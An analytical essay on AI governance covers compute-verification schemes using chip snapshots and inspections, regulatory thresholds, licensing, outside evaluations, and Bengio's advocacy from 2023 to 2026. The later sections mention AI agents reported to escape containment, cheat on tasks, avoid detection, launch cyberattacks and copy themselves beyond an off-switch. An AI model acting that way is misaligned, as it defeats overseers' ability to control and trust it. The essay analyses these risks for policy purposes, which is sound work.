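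The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the full model saved during the run. It gives inspectors hashes of the transcript so that they can detect any later changes.

Inspectors then pick chips at random. They check the serial number, look for physical tampering, read the stored fingerprints and ask for the transcript for each one. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they repeat a few short stretches between saved copies and check whether the results nearly match. They do this on a sealed set of computers that both sides trust, and never see the raw data.

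Inspectors need to check only a few chips to detect a forbidden run. If a company owns 100,000 chips, it might have used 20,000 of them throughout the past month for a run that had already passed the legal limit. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of recording at least one in 30 days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is therefore 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19. The chance of missing the run with *s* inspections is 0.81^*s*, which falls below 10 percent at *s* = 11. If the 20,000 chips were hidden among ten million worldwide, inspectors would need to check about 1,200 for the same odds.

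All this depends on inspectors knowing which chips exist. Shavit proposes counting them at the factory, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. A directory would then record each chip's owner and every resale. Random inspections would also check the directory, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors. Shavit estimates that some 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could find any training run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips.

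Shavit acknowledges several gaps in the scheme. Nobody has a provably secure way to detect a forged transcript. The same chips also run climate models and other work that the built-in software cannot reliably distinguish from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of older chips may lack the necessary security features. Once somebody has trained a forbidden model, copies of it can run on ordinary hardware that inspectors do not check.

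### Twenty thousand chips and the legal thresholds

Bengio and Privitera give the example of 20,000 chips. The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times utilization (the share of that speed achieved in practice), times the duration. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the sum is

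20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

This is six times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25, which the run would cross after about two weeks. The run stays below California's threshold of 10^26, which would take 145 days to reach. The model would therefore be subject to the stricter EU duties but not to California's law.

In 2023 it was reasonable to expect the most dangerous models to be those trained with the most compute. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*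 (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes its training is more efficient.

A lower threshold requires more inspections. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit's figures imply about 60 inspections a year to catch training runs of roughly 10^26 operations, and 771 to catch runs of 10^25. Better algorithms will keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so the legal threshold will have to keep falling and inspections will have to become more frequent.

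In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on compute verification. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He also noted that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov is right that the compute needed for dangerous abilities is the key question. Inspectors can count operations as well as before, but a given count is now a weaker guide to what the model can do.

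Regulators could use a measure that tracks ability more closely than compute does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that this one ignores the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Compute remains useful as a first filter because a regulator can estimate it before a training run finishes. Decisions about a particular model then have to rest on tests of that model. The EU Act already lets the Commission apply the stricter duties to a model below the compute threshold.

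### Chip tracking in 2026

No government appears to require anything like Shavit's snapshots. The closest commercial product does much less. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that customers could use to verify the location of their chips. Location matters for export controls, but it doesn't show what a chip is training.

The directory of owners does not exist either. Its absence was evident in December 2026, when both houses of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. With a public register and random inspections, the senators would not have had to rely on Nvidia's count.

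Recent proposals rely more on records that companies keep themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work by type and publish the share used to make models more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra audits could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with 100,000 chips could hide 6,000 of them. On the same assumptions as before, these would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough to cross the EU threshold.

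### Licences and the advantage of large firms

Without a licensing rule, a regulator has to find the danger and act after a model is released, which is too late if the weights are public. Bengio called for licensing in 2026, and the MONITOR Act would introduce it. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already handles new models.

Critics object that licences entrench large firms. A company with hundreds of lawyers can absorb the cost and delay, but a newcomer may give up, leaving fewer companies with more power. This would harm both progress and democratic participation.

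The strength of the objection depends on the threshold. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run with 20,000 chips costs about $86 million. A licence that adds an assumed $5 million in tests and paperwork raises that by 6 percent, which will not deter anyone who could afford the run. For a run that just reaches 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million, the same licence adds 36 percent. The lower threshold that now looks necessary for safety would therefore hurt smaller developers. Governments could soften this by paying for small applicants' tests or, as the FRONTIER Act does, by varying duties with the size of the developer.

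Another form of the objection is that incumbents will write the rules to keep rivals out. Incumbents do try to write the rules, but the large developers of 2025 and 2026 have pressed for lighter rules more than for high barriers, so capture may be more likely to produce a weak licence than one that excludes rivals. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticizes for being weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably making it harder to stop a dangerous model. Sam Altman's warning to the Senate about prior approval is another example of a developer favouring lighter rules.

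### Who tests the models

In an external evaluation, people outside the company look for a model's dangerous abilities and faults. They might ask the model to plan a cyberattack or help with a pathogen, try to get past its refusals, and compare the results with what a person could do unaided. Finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence of danger, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety because other testers with more time might have found one.

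Few outside tests of AI models are mandatory. The EU requires developers to test models with systemic risk, but they may run those tests themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

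American companies have made promises instead. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what their own employees have.

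Even a well-placed outside evaluator can depend heavily on the company it assesses, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. The non-profit studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Although that worry is legitimate, the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's reasoning.

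The SAFE AI Act is attractive because a government evaluator with legal powers could see such evidence without the company's permission. The evaluator would also need to be independent of the administration in power. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices. Evaluators who answer to the White House would find it hard to object if a president wanted a model released quickly, or wanted to punish the company that made it.

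## The op-ed within Bengio's public advocacy, 2023 to 2026

In the op-ed, Bengio and Privitera ask governments to require outside tests of powerful models. Within about two months, Bengio asked the US Senate for a stricter rule, and three years later he urged researchers to leave the companies that build such models. Many of his 2026 demands were already in his 2023 writing. His views changed more on how fast development should go and whether regulation would come in time.

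### From ChatGPT to the op-ed

For most of his career, Bengio expected human-level AI to be decades away. *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, his essay for TIME (Bengio, 2025), dates his change of mind to January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. He was more worried by how far private laboratories had already got than by the chatbot itself. He spoke out in March, weeks before Geoffrey Hinton, his mentor and fellow Turing laureate, left Google to give a similar warning. According to TIME, the two had reached their conclusions separately, and each expected AI to outperform people at every task within 5 to 20 years.

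That March Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 24 May he discussed AI and democracy with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in Montreal, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI*. He published his FAQ on catastrophic risks in June and testified before a Senate subcommittee in July. The op-ed followed in the autumn, and in November he became chair of the International AI Safety Report.

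In the op-ed, Bengio and Privitera say only that a pause may become necessary, a milder position than that of the letter Bengio had signed about seven months earlier. He may have concluded that the laboratories would ignore calls for a pause, or he and Privitera may have wanted to keep readers whom the letter had put off. His alarm therefore did not simply grow from the op-ed onwards.

### The Senate statement of December 2023

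On 6 December 2023 Bengio submitted a statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he thanked Privitera and twelve other people for their feedback. His main recommendation was that anyone who intends to build a potentially catastrophic system must demonstrate, before full training and before release, that it will be safe. He compared this to medicine, where a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe. He did not want the government to carry the burden of finding a model's faults.

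The outside tests that the op-ed proposes could be used under either rule, but the rules differ when a test finds nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and that a test catches four dangerous models in five. After one clean test, the chance of danger is 0.01/0.96, or about 1 percent. If the regulator has to find a fault, the company can now release the model. If the company has to show that the chance is below 0.1 percent, it needs three clean tests, which lower the chance to 0.04 percent. This assumes that the tests fail independently. Three tests that miss the same dangerous models provide little more evidence than one.

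Requiring developers to prove their models are safe gives them a reason to fund safety research, since better methods of proof would get their models approved sooner. But Bengio wrote that nobody knew how to build advanced AI that reliably follows its developers' intent. If so, a strict regulator would have to refuse the most capable systems until somebody learned how, and the rule would amount to an indefinite pause. He left some room for approval by asking for proof that a system is "sufficiently safe" and accepting that no guarantee is perfect.

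He also wanted an off-switch that the regulator could trigger. In reply to the common argument that loss of control is not a worry because a developer can simply unplug a misbehaving system, Bengio said that an unscrupulous developer might have ordered the misbehaviour or might be earning too much from the system to stop it. A regulator's switch deals with both cases. It does less against a system that has copied itself to other computers, which he raised as a danger in the same statement. It does nothing against copies of an open-weight model.

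He therefore wanted the regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide on open models. He pointed out that stripping the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 had cost only a few hundred dollars. He also wrote that governments need to know where the most advanced models are, as they do with uranium.

The op-ed and the statement both warn about concentrated power. Bengio told the senators that democracy would need protection even if people never lost control of AI, and he repeated his proposal for several non-profit laboratories. But the statement hardly mentions the benefits of AI, which are prominent in the op-ed, apart from a remark that solving the safety problem would have great commercial value. The forum's title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", so the difference may reflect the occasion more than any change of mind.

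### SB 1047 and the essays of 2025

In 2024 Bengio defended a California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models with training costs above $100 million to assess the risks, run basic safety tests and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. He called these requirements a "bare minimum" in an August article in Fortune that the bill's sponsor had helped to arrange.

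The bill was much weaker than what he had asked of the Senate. It relied on developers to assess themselves, although he wrote in the same article that society could not let companies "grade their own homework". He valued it because it would make promises that companies had already made legally binding, so that a careful company would not lose out to a careless one. The threshold was also high enough to exempt the op-ed's own example, a training run on 20,000 chips, which would have cost about $86 million on the assumptions used earlier.

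Bengio wrote his article in reply to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who thought the bill would harm American AI. He answered that the cost threshold spared start-ups, and that the law already regulates cars and electrical appliances without stopping innovation. The first answer is incomplete, because a start-up that builds on a large company's open models has no compliance costs but still loses the models it depends on if the large company stops releasing them for fear of the law. On openness, Bengio replied that a democratic process should weigh the risks against the benefits, rather than leaving the decision to whichever company is most reckless.

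Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024. In Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, Bengio argued for two lighter measures: published safety plans with whistleblower protection, and legal liability. A company that fears a lawsuit has to consider what a reasonable developer would do, but the government does not tell it how to build its models. Bengio thought this would stimulate innovation, as the op-ed had also argued.

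In 2025 he wrote more about the design of AI. In a May essay for TIME, he compared AI development to driving a family up an unfamiliar mountain road in fog, and presented LawZero's Scientist AI as headlights and guardrails. He hoped Scientist AI would speed up the search for drugs and new materials. He complained that most countries cared more about accelerating AI than regulating it.

A second essay in December, Time's *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, praised AI's contributions to health and climate research and called for "public buy-in" to decisions about its future. Bengio was increasingly optimistic that technical solutions were possible, but unsure whether they would come in time. He also thought the current approach might be nearing its limits in capability and safety. His guess about capability now looks wrong, since frontier models kept improving through 2026.

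### The autumn of 2026

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, posted on 11 September 2026, Bengio discussed recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment, cheated on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks. He expected such behaviour to worsen as AI grows more capable unless developers change how they train it. That month he also addressed the UN Security Council and published the text as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. On 8 October the news site Transformer published his open letter to AI lab employees, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

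| Point | Late 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Senate statement: government authorization for very powerful systems | UN speech: licences for frontier AI, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy |
| Burden of proof | Op-ed: outside tests required by law. Senate statement: developers must show safety before full training and release | UN speech: developers must satisfy independent experts before training and release |
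| Who decides | Op-ed: the public, mainly through governments | UN speech: "us all", with international agreements |
| Liability insurance | Senate statement: no proposal | UN speech: compulsory |
| Slowing down | Op-ed: a pause may become necessary | Open letter: "We need to slow down" |
| Regulation in time | Senate statement: urgent, but unlikely to protect people perfectly | Open letter: not on track to be sufficient in time |
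| Benefits | Op-ed: useful applications of existing AI, and later progress | UN speech: AI that stays under control and supports "human joy and endeavour" |

Bengio's positions on licensing and the burden of proof have barely changed since December 2023, but his call for compulsory insurance is new. Insurance would charge companies for the risk they create. If an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, a fair annual premium is $100 million. Cutting the chance to 0.1 percent would lower the premium to $10 million, so a company would save money if it could do that for less than $90 million a year. But insurance cannot replace licensing for the worst dangers, because no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, and premiums give a company no reason to prevent damage beyond what its policy covers. Even in nuclear energy, one of Bengio's models, American law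 caps what operators must pay after an accident.

Bengio still called for regulation despite his doubts about it. Five days after the open letter, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that he had backed the call for an international regulator and a demand that companies make AI breaches public. In New York he had told diplomats that humanity had managed catastrophic risks before. The letter to employees instead cites the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year. He may have chosen each example to suit its audience, since diplomats can write a treaty and engineers can resign.

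### Whether he still thinks the three aims are compatible

One could conclude that Bengio has given up the op-ed's central claim. A slowdown at the frontier sacrifices some progress in capability, at least for a time, and he adds in his letter, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this means no benefit could justify even a small risk of catastrophe. It would also leave the public little to decide, since a democratic process would have no acceptable level of risk to set. His tone stayed urgent afterwards. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026) takes its title from his words in an interview published on 24 November.

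But he can hardly mean the sentence about risk literally. He told TIME in 2023 that he could not bring the risks to zero, but that cutting them by a factor of ten was worth doing. The Scientist AI also allows some risk, because it blocks an agent's actions only when their risk exceeds a threshold.

The evidence fits better with the view that Bengio's claim has become conditional. He still expects large benefits, provided that AI is safe by design and society has time to prepare. Fortune reported in January 2026 that he had become more optimistic about a technical solution, even as companies poured money into agents because that was where they could "make the fast buck". In September he told AFP that society needed time to put institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards in place, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He thought the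 world could still move closer to democratic values and the sharing of power. Even the open letter says that he has "never been more confident" of a path to controllable AI, and that he and others like him lack time and people. His support for a pause in March 2023 also fits this view, since he still wrote the op-ed that autumn.

The conditions are hard to meet. The op-ed could cite AI tutors and other uses of models that already existed, but the benefits Bengio described in 2025 and 2026 depend much more on an approach that LawZero is still developing and on a slowdown that the companies say they cannot make alone. If the Scientist AI turns out to be much less capable than ordinary agents, a society that insists on it will have to give up some progress after all.

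Privitera also sounded worried in 2026. On 22 September he gave a keynote in Berlin about when AI might match people across most tasks, how uncertain the estimates are and what this could mean for Europe (AI & Data Summit and Quantum Summit, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, 2026). He then joined a panel with two members of the German parliament, the Christian Democrat Ralph Brinkhaus and the Green Rebecca Lenhard (AI & Data Summit and Quantum Summit, *Panel*, 2026). In October he told German television, "I am worried", and said he thought we were heading for a situation that is hard to imagine (*phoenix persönlich*, 2026, translated from German). His worry is close to Bengio's, but it does not commit him to Bengio's remedies.

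### Critics who think the risks overstated

The Korea Times reported that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September 2026. Other sceptics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. In his UN speech, Bengio said that he understood the distrust but that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The charge of marketing fits Bengio poorly, since he blames the companies and sells no frontier model, although he does have an institution, LawZero, to fund. Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars (about 216 million US dollars) in September.

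A better objection is that an agent can disobey instructions without being close to permanently escaping human control. Bengio concedes part of this. He told AFP that the destruction of humanity was "an extreme", and he told the Senate in 2023 that there was a limit to anyone's confidence about dangers that nobody had reproduced in a laboratory. In May 2025 his examples came from controlled experiments, but by 2026 he could cite agents that had attacked real targets. That strengthens his case that control can fail, but his view that the failures will grow more severe depends on hypotheses about training. He argues that governments should act despite the uncertainty because the harm could be so great. This is persuasive for measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, but a long slowdown would be far more burdensome and so needs stronger evidence.

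Some critics think talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. In an interview with the podcast Obsolete, Bengio called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety false and argued that good regulation would help with all kinds of risk. Liability and incident reporting probably help with both present harms and catastrophic risks, but a regulator with limited staff still has to divide its inspectors between looking for bias and looking for dangerous abilities.

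### Critics who would stay inside the laboratories

The companies argue that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build such AI first. American executives say this about China and, as Bengio notes, about one another. He rejects the argument because he thinks neither country and none of the companies can yet build it safely. If he is right, winning the race would not make the winner safe. His reply will not fully persuade a government that believes its own laboratories are somewhat safer than its rival's.

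Researchers who worry about safety have a different reason to stay. Bengio grants in his letter that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Insiders can also speak out without leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, key staff who remained publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

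Bengio replies that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon on an atmosphere of resignation, in which people keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as they can. He also admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. This makes his warning about motivated reasoning somewhat more credible, though he is also recruiting for organizations like his own.

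The effect of a safety researcher leaving a company for a non-profit depends heavily on who replaces them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the researcher's safety work is worth three units at the company, because of access to the newest models, and one unit at the non-profit. If the replacement is 80 percent as good, the move loses 0.6 units at the company and gains one at the non-profit. If the replacement is half as good, the move loses 1.5 units and still gains one. Bengio would dispute the three-to-one ratio, since safety work that helps a company ship sooner may be worth little or even do harm. He is also appealing to many people at once, and a mass departure would make good replacements scarce. That would weaken safety work at the companies unless the departures also forced them to slow down.
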